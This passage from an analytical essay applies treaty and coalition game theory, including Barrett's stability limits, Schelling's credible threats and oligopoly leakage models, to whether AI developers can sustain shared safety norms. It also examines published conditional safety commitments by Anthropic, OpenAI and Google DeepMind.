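| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three countries sign. A country that leaves a treaty of four cuts 40 units instead of 160, which saves it 3,000 in costs. The remaining three then cut 120 units each instead of 160. The total cut falls by 240 units, so the leaver loses 2,400 in benefits and gains 600 overall. A country leaving a treaty of three would save 1,600 in costs and lose 1,600 in benefits, and Barrett assumes that a country in that position signs.

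A country that leaves a treaty of *m* members saves 200(*m*² − 1) and loses 800(*m* − 1), so it gains by leaving whenever *m* is above 3. Each new member makes all the others take on more work, so the saving from leaving grows faster than the loss. With these cost and benefit curves, the limit stays at three members however many countries there are. Here the treaty of three achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

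A norm that costs every member a fixed amount, as in the example of the five developers, can have a larger stable coalition. In Barrett's later model, which has fixed costs, the stable coalition's size is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*. This equals Schelling's *k* unless *c*/*b* is a whole number. The next table applies this formula to five equal developers with 20 points each, at different costs.

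| Cost per member | Stable coalition | Total gain if all five joined | Total gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 95 | 38 |
| 14 | 3 | 55 | 33 |
| 18 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five developers join only when the cost is 24. At that cost, the norm would end if any member left, but the cost uses up nearly all the benefit. When the cost is low and the potential gains are large, two developers are enough to make the norm viable, and the other three can leave the work to them.

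Barrett found the same pattern on a larger scale. If cooperating has a cost of 149 to the country that does it and a benefit of 1 to every country, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each gains 1. If the cost is 4 and the benefit is 3, 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but only two would sign.

A treaty may also add little because its members would have acted without one, so near-universal membership is weak evidence that an agreement has changed much. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, was partly a treaty of this kind. He estimated that the benefits of a ban exceeded its costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. The treaty's harder tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries that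 had not signed.

### What a leaver expects

These results depend heavily on what a member expects the others to do if it leaves. Three expectations give three different answers for the unequal developers at a cost of 14:

| If one member leaves, it expects the others to | Stable coalitions that follow the norm |
|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | None |
| Carry on only if the norm still pays them | The 4 smallest viable ones |
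| Abandon the norm | All 14 viable ones |

If the others would carry on without it, a member that leaves saves 14 and loses at most 10 in safety, so every member leaves. If the others would all give up, a member that leaves gets 0, so even the coalition of all five holds together. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, made the general point that viable and stable coalitions are the same when members expect the others to give up if one leaves.

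Much of the disagreement among economists is about how the remaining countries respond when one leaves a treaty. In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) contrasted a pessimistic school, which holds that only small groups will sign a treaty, with an optimistic school, which expects every country to sign. The optimists assume that one country's departure makes the whole agreement collapse. The threat of collapse gives countries a reason to stay, but carrying it out requires the remaining countries to give up a treaty that may still benefit them. Barrett's assumption, that they reconsider and do what then suits them best, is easier to defend unless something commits them to quitting.

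The number of signatories also depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. Of the four sets of curves compared in Barrett's report for the FAO, one produced no signatories, two produced at most two or three, and the last produced anywhere from none to all, depending on the parameter values. Nobody has measured these curves for AI developers, so the pollution model's figure of three is not a forecast for them. The incentive behind that figure is more general, because a member has a reason to leave if the coalition would remain viable without it.

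Most of these models also allow only one agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco report that if countries can sign different agreements, several coalitions usually form. This would not help the five developers, because once any viable coalition exists, the outsiders hold at most 40 points. If they all showed restraint, each would gain at most 10 from it and give up 14. Schelling had noticed that a coalition can be so large that the outsiders have no reason to form their own.

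### Four replies

The models usually assume identical countries, but real countries differ. Barrett acknowledged this and thought the differences might make it easier to see who would join, since some countries gain more than others. Differences can also allow several outcomes, as they do here, where stable coalitions have two, three or four members. Carraro and Siniscalco cite computer simulations with unequal countries, which mostly confirmed that stable coalitions are small.

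Differences in how much developers care about safety could matter more than differences in size. If A valued each point of restraint at 0.4 instead of 0.25, its own 40 points would be worth 16 to it, more than the cost of 14, so it would follow the norm even without an agreement. A would then be Olson's member with unusually strong demand. The other four would have no reason to join it, because even B would gain only 5 from its own restraint.

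The example has ruled out payments so far, but the members could also pay outsiders to join. If A joined BCDE, the other four would gain 40 together and A would lose only 4, so a total payment of 5 to A would leave all five better off. Each of the four would then get 9.75, but if B left, the rest would still hold 80 points and B would get 20. Carraro and Siniscalco found in their 1993 paper that payments can enlarge a coalition, and even bring in everyone, but only with some form of commitment that prevents the members who pay from leaving once the outsider has joined.

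More farsighted members might hesitate to leave. Suppose all five developers follow the norm and get 11 each. B leaves to free ride, and then C does the same. A, D and E still hold 60 points, so the norm continues and they get 1 each. A could now leave as well, expecting the norm to lapse and B and C to come back to restore it, since a gain of 1 is better than nothing. A would then get 15 and B would get 1. If B foresees this, it is better off staying and keeping its 11.

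But the process might not stop there. D could leave next, hoping to draw A back in. Carraro and Siniscalco report that an agreement among all countries can be stable if members look ahead in this way, but not if each member must correctly predict how the others will react.

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a free rider later. Under a strategy called Grim, everyone follows the norm until somebody breaks it, and after that nobody ever follows it again. In theory this can keep a group of any size following the norm, provided its members care enough about the future, because a single free ride isn't worth losing the norm permanently.

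Barrett objected that nobody would want to carry out the punishment. Once someone has defected, all the members would be better off forgiving the defector and starting again, and diplomats who can meet at any time would agree to do so. He therefore considered only punishments that the punishers would not want to cancel. The best of these is Getting-Even, a strategy in which the defector makes amends by cooperating for a period while the others defect.

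In the earlier example of five equal developers and a cost of 14, each of the other four gets 5 from the defector's restraint while it makes amends, and bears no cost. If they forgave it immediately, each would get 11, so they would forgive it and the threat would fail. With four developers in total, full cooperation would give each 6, so they would also forgive. With three, it would give each only 1, so they would rather take the 5 and the threat would work. The limit is therefore three, the same as in the model without repetition. Barrett proved that the two limits always agree when costs are fixed.

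Barrett warned readers to be careful about applying his theory to companies. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so members can't simply walk away. Where the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which makes them less likely to agree to cancel a punishment. Either condition could make a coalition of developers more stable than the treaty models suggest.

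Neither condition would get A to join, since a contract binds only the companies that sign it. At a cost of 14, B, C, D and E gain from following the norm without A, and A already gets the full benefit of their restraint. Joining would make A worse off by 4, and the four can't use their restraint to pressure A as long as A expects them to keep following the norm.

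## When a threat to withhold participation is credible

The four could try to change that expectation by telling A, "Join, or we drop the norm." If the cost is 14, A would get 11 by joining and nothing if the norm lapsed, so it would give in if it believed the threat. Whether A should believe it depends on what the four would gain or lose by following the norm after A refused.

### Working backwards

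Game theorists test whether a threat is credible by backward induction, working from the last decision in a game back to the first. Here the four make their announcement, A joins or refuses, and the four then decide whether to follow the norm. The table gives the payoffs at two costs, first for each of the four and then for A.

| Outcome | Cost 14 | Cost 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All five follow the norm | 11, 11 | 9, 9 |
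| The four follow it without A | 1, 15 | −1, 15 |
| A follows it without the four | 10, −4 | 10, −6 |
| Nobody follows it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the cost is 14 and A has refused, the four get 1 each by following the norm and 0 by dropping it, so they follow it. Their threat to drop it is therefore empty. A foresees this and refuses, because refusing gives it 15 and joining gives it 11.

At a cost of 16, the four would lose 1 each by following the norm without A, so their threat to drop it is credible. A gets 9 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. The four end up with 9 each, compared with 1 when the norm costs less, because they would no longer follow it without A.

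Thomas Schelling made the credibility of threats a central subject of bargaining theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He used "threat" only for an announcement that the speaker will do something they would rather not do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he called the announcement a warning. In his terms, the four are warning A when the cost is 16 and threatening A when it is 14. The warning only has to inform A of the facts, but the threat is credible only if something would force the four to act against their interest.

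A also needs protection. If it committed to the norm unconditionally, giving up 16, the four could leave A to follow it alone and get 10 each instead of 9. A should therefore join only on condition that the four follow the norm too. If they then dropped it, A would as well, and they would get nothing.

### When the threat works

The four's threat has to meet two conditions. They must prefer no norm to following it without A, and A must prefer joining to having no norm. Let *b* be the benefit that each of the four gets from a point of restraint, and *a* the benefit that A gets. The conditions are then:

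60*b* < *c* < 100*a*

When *a* and *b* are both 0.25, the threat works at any cost between 15 and 25.

If A cares less about safety, even a credible threat can fail. When joining costs 16, A joins only if *a* is above 0.16. If *a* were 0.12, A would lose 4 by joining, so it would rather let the four drop the norm than join.

The threat also fails if the four care more about safety. At a cost of 16, it stops being credible once *b* is above about 0.267, because each of them then values 60 points of restraint at more than 16. They would lose their leverage if they valued restraint only 7 percent more.

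Both conditions can hold at the same cost only if *a* is more than 60 percent of *b*, meaning that A cares about safety more than 60 percent as much as the others do. This threshold is the other four's combined share of development, so it would be lower if A were larger. If A had 60 points, the threshold would be 40 percent, because the others could achieve less without A.

This is a problem for developers that want safety norms, because those most eager to propose a norm have the most to lose by dropping it, and outsiders know that. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A rival that believed him would expect Anthropic to hold back when the danger was greatest, whatever the rival itself did.

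### Making an empty threat believable

Schelling's remedy was to gain bargaining power by limiting one's own choices. In his best-known example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller knows that he won't.

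At a cost of 14, the four could do the same with a small penalty. Each gains only 1 by following the norm without A, so a penalty of 2 for doing so would make each prefer to drop it. A would then get 0 by refusing and 11 by joining. If A joins, nobody incurs the penalty.

E, which has 10 percent of the work, could make the whole group's threat credible without the consent of B, C and D. Suppose E alone accepts the penalty. If A refuses, E drops out, leaving B, C and D with 50 points. These are worth 12.5 to each of them, less than the 14 each loses by following the norm, so they drop it too.

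This penalty has three problems. It would punish a developer for being careful, which would be hard to explain to its employees, customers or regulators. If the four owed the penalties to each other, they could agree to waive them as soon as A refused, so the money would have to go to an outsider with no reason to forgive the debt. A could also commit first by making it too expensive for itself to join, and then the penalty would only ensure that nobody followed the norm.

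Reputation might take the place of a formal penalty. If the five expect to negotiate over a series of similar norms, the four might drop one so that A takes them seriously next time. Each of the four would lose 1 now and gain 10 in every later negotiation where A gave in. But in the last negotiation, the four would have no reputation left to protect, so they would follow the norm without A. They would therefore gain nothing by being tough in the negotiation before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Reinhard Selten described this backward reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), though he doubted that real people would reason that way. Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), showed that even a little doubt about a player's true payoffs can make a reputation for toughness worthwhile.

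A's doubt also helps the four within a single negotiation. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that the four would drop the norm if A refused. At a cost of 14, A expects 15(1 − *p*) from refusing and gets 11 from joining, so it joins if *p* is more than 4/15, or about 27 percent. The four don't have to convince A that they would certainly drop the norm. Schelling gave much attention to such threats, which leave something to chance.

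A might be unsure because it can't observe what the norm costs the others. It would join at a cost of 14 to itself if it thought there was a 30 percent chance that the norm cost the others 16. The four therefore have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and A has a reason to discount what they say.

### Minimum participation clauses

The four could also write their threat into the agreement as a minimum participation clause, like the Kyoto Protocol's 55 percent rule. Suppose that following the norm costs each developer 16 and the clause requires all five to sign. If the other four have signed, a developer gets 9 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others has refused, the agreement doesn't take effect, and the developer gets 0 either way. So no developer can lose by signing. In a stag hunt, removing that risk may be enough for the parties to cooperate.

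If D refuses to sign despite the clause, the other four still hold 90 points. They would gain 6.5 each by following the norm without D, so they have a good reason to amend the clause or sign a new agreement without it. D would then get 22.5 instead of 9. If D expects this, the clause gives it no reason to sign.

The same thing can happen after the agreement takes effect. A clause about joining doesn't by itself end the agreement when a member leaves. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the default is that a treaty doesn't terminate merely because the number of parties falls below the number it needed to enter into force.

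A requirement that everyone join is therefore credible against a particular developer only if the others would lose by going on without it. The costs at which that happens are different for developers of different sizes:

| Cost per member | Credible against A | Credible against B or C | Credible against D or E | Gain to each if all five join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | No | No | 11 |
| 16 | Yes | No | No | 9 |
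| 21 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The threat is most credible against A because the others lose the most when A is absent. The clause is credible against everyone only at costs between 22.5 and 25, when cooperation has little left to gain. This is another form of Barrett's result about treaties.

The four could choose a lower threshold. At a cost of 16, a group needs 64 points to break even, so a threshold of 64 is credible because a group with fewer points would not want to proceed. B, C, D and E have only 60 points between them, so this clause still puts pressure on A. But it lets some of the smaller developers free ride. For example, once A, B and C have joined, D and E can stay out and get 20 each, while the members get 4 each. A group might accept that if its main concern is the largest developer.

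### What people do in experiments

Backward induction assumes that people follow a norm whenever it leaves them slightly better off. Experiments suggest that many people won't if someone else gets most of the benefit without contributing.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied groups whose members could set up an institution to punish participants who failed to contribute to a public good. Players first chose whether to take part, and those who did then had to agree unanimously to create the institution. Anyone who stayed out could benefit without facing punishment. In theory, an institution that covers only part of the group can form, because its members gain from it. In the experiment, players did form institutions, which raised both cooperation and the group's earnings. But players were often unwilling to set up an institution that let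 others free ride, even when they would have gained from it themselves.

Their vote closely resembles the decision that B, C, D and E face after A has refused. At a cost of 14, the theory predicts that the four will accept 1 each and let A have 15. The behaviour Kosfeld and colleagues observed suggests that some groups would rather have nothing. Experiments with the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, provide similar evidence. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Responders often reject small offers.

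Resentment can therefore make a threat credible when the payoffs don't. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI developers. A player who rejects an unfair deal in a laboratory gives up a few dollars, whereas developers who dropped a safety norm out of resentment would increase a danger to themselves and everyone else. A company's executives and directors would also have to discuss the decision, and they may be less willing than an annoyed individual to accept a loss for the sake of revenge. But the threat can still work if A thinks there is about a one in four chance that the others will carry it out.

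How members set the norm also matters. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm compared several sets of rules for coalitions in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014). When the rules required members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, few players joined, as theory predicts. Contrary to expectation, asking less of members didn't attract more of them. The best results came when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members, with more players joining and members contributing more.

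In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Schmidt and Ockenfels tested two ways of negotiating among players who had different costs and benefits and could choose not to take part. Some groups negotiated a single commitment that would apply to every participant, while others negotiated individual commitments. The groups that negotiated a single commitment cooperated more.

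The five-developer example helps explain why the lowest-proposal rule might work. Suppose that developers could follow the norm in part, with losses and gains in proportion, and that each gives up 16 by complying fully. A developer that restrains itself by an extra 10 percent on its own gives up 1.6 and gains at most 1, even if it is developer A. If its proposal raises the level for all five by the same amount, it still gives up 1.6 but gains 2.5. A member that proposes less knows that all the others will do less too, because the rule carries out the threat automatically.

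But the rule binds only those who join. If A stays out, an extra 10 percent from the other four costs each of them 1.6 and brings each 1.5, so they would propose nothing. At a full cost of 14, the same step would cost each of them 1.4, and they would go ahead without A. The rule removes members' temptation to do less than each other, but it does not change whether the group can manage without A.

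### What developers have promised

Several AI developers have published statements about how their conduct depends on their rivals'. Such a statement can be a threat to do harm unless others comply, a promise to accept a burden if others do too, or an exit that lets the developer abandon a commitment if others don't match it.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main safety commitment looked unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments for three situations:

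- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay its own work if necessary.
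- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The commitment about Anthropic's lead is a promise to the public that gives competitors no reason to be careful. A rival can end the delay by catching up, whether or not its own models are safe.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is closer to a bargaining offer. It works like a minimum participation clause that requires every developer at the highest level of capability to take part, so a single careless rival at that level, however small, releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic also decides whether the condition is met, and it acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell. A competitor that restrains itself therefore can't count on Anthropic to do the same.

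In the introduction to the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic is thus withholding only the ambitious part, and a rival that refuses to cooperate would still benefit from the rest.

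If Anthropic believes that restraining itself alone would make the world less safe, its refusal to act alone is credible. This corresponds to a cost above 15 in the example. But in the July version, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that none of the three commitments covers. It made that change in April and described it as mostly a clarification. The change reassures anyone worried about Anthropic's models, but it also gives a rival more reason to hope that Anthropic will hold back even if the rival does not.

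Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start, and that moving from an unconditional commitment to a conditional one was a massive change. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if somebody else released one first.

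Anthropic could rewrite its commitment, so it was never a commitment in Schelling's sense, but other people had relied on its plain wording. GovAI also reported that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive, unrelated to its rivals, not to declare that it had reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer may therefore escape an expensive commitment without openly breaking it.

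Anthropic made a broader offer in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if reliable ways to verify a pause existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. One laboratory could pause immediately, but this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change who was in front.

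"We expect" is a forecast, and the offer depends on verification systems that did not yet exist. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, read the offer as a market leader's public statement that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued that every company and state would have a strong incentive to defect from a pause, and that nobody could enforce one against a sufficiently powerful government.

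In a stag hunt, even a non-binding offer to pause if others do gives rivals some of the reassurance they need. A rival that wants to race no matter what others do has no use for the offer and wouldn't be threatened by its withdrawal, since the rival would lose only a pause it didn't want.

The other two leading developers have written clauses that plainly give them a way out of their commitments. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In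 the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

None of these texts contains a demand on a particular rival, so none is a threat in the ordinary sense. They could still influence rivals, since a developer considering lower safeguards has to consider that others may then lower theirs. That would deter it only if it minded the extra risk. If one developer does relax its rules, the others may have grounds to relax theirs, and each can say that it is only responding.

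In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic, which he thought was then ahead, should release no new top-level model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or someone else caught up. Anthropic would be promising to wait and warning that it would stop waiting if OpenAI moved. OpenAI would have had good reason to believe the warning, because Anthropic would want to release a competing product in that case anyway, and OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to want to avoid that. A threat to compete is easier to believe than one to give up safety that the developer itself values.

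### Going first

Conditional offers can leave everyone waiting for everyone else, as in a stag hunt. Someone may have to go first, and environmental economists have long disagreed about whether that helps or hurts.

Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) gives the main argument against going first. It analyses a country that cuts its pollution further than its own interest requires, hoping to do good. If countries don't negotiate, others may respond by polluting more, though total pollution still falls. If they negotiate, the early cut can weaken the country's bargaining position, because the others already have part of what they wanted from it. Total pollution after the negotiations can then be higher than if the country had behaved selfishly.

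This can happen with the five developers. At a cost of 16, the four have a credible threat, and A joins to avoid losing the norm. If they instead set an example by committing to the norm before talking to A, A gets 15 by staying out and 9 by joining, so it stays out. The four then lose 1 each instead of gaining 9 each, and the norm covers 60 points of development instead of all 100. At a cost of 14, committing first does no such damage, because A already expects the four to follow the norm. Hoel's objection therefore applies only to groups that have leverage to lose.

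The case for leading by example depends on factors this calculation leaves out, including information. Benjamin Hermalin, in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), showed that a leader who knows more than its followers can convince them that an effort is worthwhile by making the effort itself. A developer that accepts an expensive limit gives others some evidence that it takes the danger seriously and that a company can survive the limit. This evidence could raise A's estimate of *a*, and A might then join for its own reasons.

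Many people also respond to cooperation with cooperation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), asked players in a public goods experiment how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, even though giving nothing would have earned them the most. About a third gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Going first therefore works well only if the largest developer behaves like the players who gave more when others did.

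Amodei's argument relies more on markets than on goodwill. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to publish safety methods that competitors can copy and to make responsible conduct attractive to employees and customers. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, Amodei wrote, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he said, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's success, and no independent measurement supports it. He also conceded that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

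If the mechanism is real, it can work without any threat, because following the norm would bring A recruits or customers and so reduce its net cost. But in the example, A follows the norm regardless of what others do only if its net cost is below 10, so at a cost of 16 the extra recruits and customers would have to be worth more than 6 to it. A smaller reduction that applied to everyone could even backfire. If shared methods lowered the cost from 16 to 14 for all five, A would know that the other four could manage without it.

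A developer's first step also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in September 2026 and took only one of them alone, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He said that common limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry and, in some cases, government support. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by letting evaluators in, but this doesn't let competitors get ahead while Anthropic stands still. It also helps create the verification that any later conditional agreement would depend on. According to Amodei, the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies had advocated similar steps by November, although that doesn't establish that Anthropic's example was the reason.

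In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without an assurance from anyone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI later acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and called for common standards so that careful developers would not fall behind. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI described the pause as the kind of choice it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company that believes its own models are dangerous may therefore stop regardless of what its rivals do, which is good for safety but leaves it with little to bargain with.

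A group could reduce the conflict between example and leverage by restraining itself for a limited time. At a cost of 16, the four could follow the norm for a trial period and announce that they will renew it only if A joins. They would lose 1 each during the trial. They would want to stop when it ended, so A would have reason to believe them, and A would have seen by then that the norm is workable. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026, was also temporary, but it came with no conditions for competitors, who could benefit from any safety it brought without doing anything to prolong it.

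## How the largest developer responds when others hold back

The five-developer example has so far assumed that A carries on as before when the others hold back. In practice, a developer whose rivals slow down may win their customers, hire their engineers and buy the chips they no longer want. If it expands its AI development as a result, it offsets part of the effect of their restraint. This is leakage, a familiar problem in climate policy. When one group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more.

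Suppose B, C, D and E follow the norm without A, and A undoes 10 percent of their restraint. Their 60 points then count for only 54, which are worth 13.5 to each developer. Each gives up 14 to follow the norm, so each loses 0.5 instead of gaining 1. Leakage of just under 7 percent is enough to eliminate their gain.

Leakage limits what the four can achieve alone, but it improves their bargaining position. They would now lose by following the norm without A, so their threat to drop the norm is credible, and A should join to get 11 instead of nothing. A could escape this pressure by committing not to speed up. The four could then follow the norm without A again without losing by it, and A would get 15 from their restraint.

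A might also slow down when the others do, because it no longer has to hurry to stay ahead. At a cost of 16, the four lose 1 each if A keeps its pace. If A slowed down by the equivalent of 6 points without joining, they would gain 0.5 each. They would then follow the norm whether or not A joined, so they could no longer credibly threaten to drop it, though they would already have some of what they wanted from A.

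Economists call firms' choices strategic substitutes if one firm does more when another does less, and strategic complements if they move in the same direction. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) used this distinction in *Multimarket Oligopoly* to work out when a firm gains from acting aggressively. The distinction also helps explain when a group gains from holding back.

### When firms compete on quantity

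A group of firms that cuts its output together can lose money even though the price rises. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) shows this for identical firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to make while taking the others' output as given. The paper is about mergers, but the result also applies to a cartel whose members set their total output as one firm would.

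Let *G* be the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product, minus the cost of making one unit. Each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1, so if total output is *Q*, every firm earns *G* − *Q* on each unit it sells. A firm earns the most by making half the difference between *G* and the other firms' combined output. Its output then equals its earnings per unit. With *N* independent sellers, each therefore makes *G*/(*N* + 1) units and earns the square of that amount.

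Now let *k* of the *n* firms act as one. (Here *k* is the size of any group, whereas Schelling's *k* was the smallest one that gains.) There are now *n* − *k* + 1 sellers, so the group earns *G*²/(*n* − *k* + 2)² in total. Before, its members together earned *kG*²/(*n* + 1)². The group gains only if:

(*n* + 1)² > *k*(*n* − *k* + 2)²

With five firms, the left side is 36. The right side is 50 for a group of two, 48 for three, 36 for four and 20 for five. Groups of two or three therefore lose by restricting output together, a group of four breaks even, and a group of all five gains. The table shows what happens if *G* is 60.

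| Firms in the group | Group's output, before and after | Outsiders' output, before and after | Share of the cut undone | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | – | – | 100 |
| 2 | 20, 12 | 30, 36 | 75% | 72 | 144 |
| 3 | 30, 15 | 20, 30 | 67% | 75 | 225 |
| 4 | 40, 20 | 10, 20 | 50% | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 50, 30 | – | – | 180 | – |

The loss comes entirely from the outsiders' response. If three firms formed a group and the other two kept their combined output at 20, the three would cut theirs from 30 to 20 and earn 400 together, up from 300. But the outsiders produce more at the higher price, and the group cuts further in response, until it makes 15 units and earns 225.

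In the 1980 working-paper version of *Losses from Merger*, Salant and colleagues calculated that a group always loses if it contains less than 80 percent of the firms. The required share is lowest in an industry with five firms. In a large enough industry, even a group containing 98 percent of the firms can lose. They also noted that outsiders always gain more than members.

*Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) reviews how much such results depend on timing. A group that can commit to its output before outsiders choose theirs always does at least as well as one that chooses at the same time, but it may do so without restraint. In the example, two firms committing first would raise their combined output from 20 to 30 to discourage the others, and three would leave theirs at 30. Four would cut theirs from 40 to 30 and earn 112.5 each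 instead of 100. A small group that wants to profit from moving first should therefore expand its output, which is the opposite of what a safety norm requires.

### When firms compete on price

Small groups do much better if firms set prices instead of quantities and their products differ somewhat. Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, found that groups of any size gain under these conditions, and that larger groups gain more. When the members raise their prices, outsiders find it profitable to raise theirs too, which adds to the members' gains.

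Suppose five firms have no production costs. Each sells 174 units, minus 5 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of each rival's price. If they set prices separately, each charges $29 and earns $4,205. If two of them set their prices together, they each charge $33, and the other three respond by charging $30. Each member of the pair then earns $4,356, and each outsider earns $4,500.

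Each member of the pair gains $151, mostly because of how the outsiders respond. If the outsiders had stayed at $29, each member would have gained only about $53. The outsiders still do better than the members, but a group of two now benefits from acting.

### What changes when developers value safety

Competition between AI developers has features of both the quantity model and the price model. If members of a coalition limit how much computing power they use or how many customers they serve, outsiders can take some of the business, as in the quantity model. Safety effort looks more like a price. If rivals copy each other's cuts in safety work, as Askell and colleagues argued, they may also copy increases, because a company loses less ground by testing for longer when its rivals do the same.

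If four developers adopt a norm of delaying new models by three months for testing, the fifth and largest could also spend three more months on testing without falling behind, or it could release its model on schedule and sign up the others' customers. Its choice depends partly on whether it already wanted to do more testing.

Developers that also care about safety may find restraint worthwhile even when it is unprofitable. In the quantity model, total output falls whenever a group restrains itself, even if the group loses money. Suppose lower output means lower risk. Members of smaller groups then give up more profit for each unit of reduction. In a group of two, each member gives up 28 in profit to reduce total output by 2, or 14 per unit. In a group of three, each gives up 25 to reduce it by 5, or 5 per unit. With four, total output falls by 10 and the members lose nothing. These figures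 only show the pattern, because firms that valued safety would have produced less from the start.

This calculation counts every unit of output as equally dangerous. If outsiders are less careful, leakage moves work to developers who do more harm with it. When the group of three cuts 15 units, outsiders add 10. If each of those 10 carries twice the risk of a member's unit, the cut increases total risk. For the group of four, total risk would stay the same. A coalition of careful developers therefore has to consider who would take over its work, as well as how much.

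### Saudi Arabia and OPEC

Salant and colleagues first noticed losses from collusion in a computer model meant to approximate the world oil market. That market also has the best-known cartel that relies on one large member. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and allies such as Russia, together called OPEC+, set a production target for each member. According to *OPEC+ holds December oil output steady to support market stability* (Akpan, 2026), the seven countries that manage the main voluntary cuts had a combined target of 31.01 million barrels a day for December 2026. Saudi Arabia's share was 10.478 million, about a third, and Russia's was almost as large, at 9.949 million.

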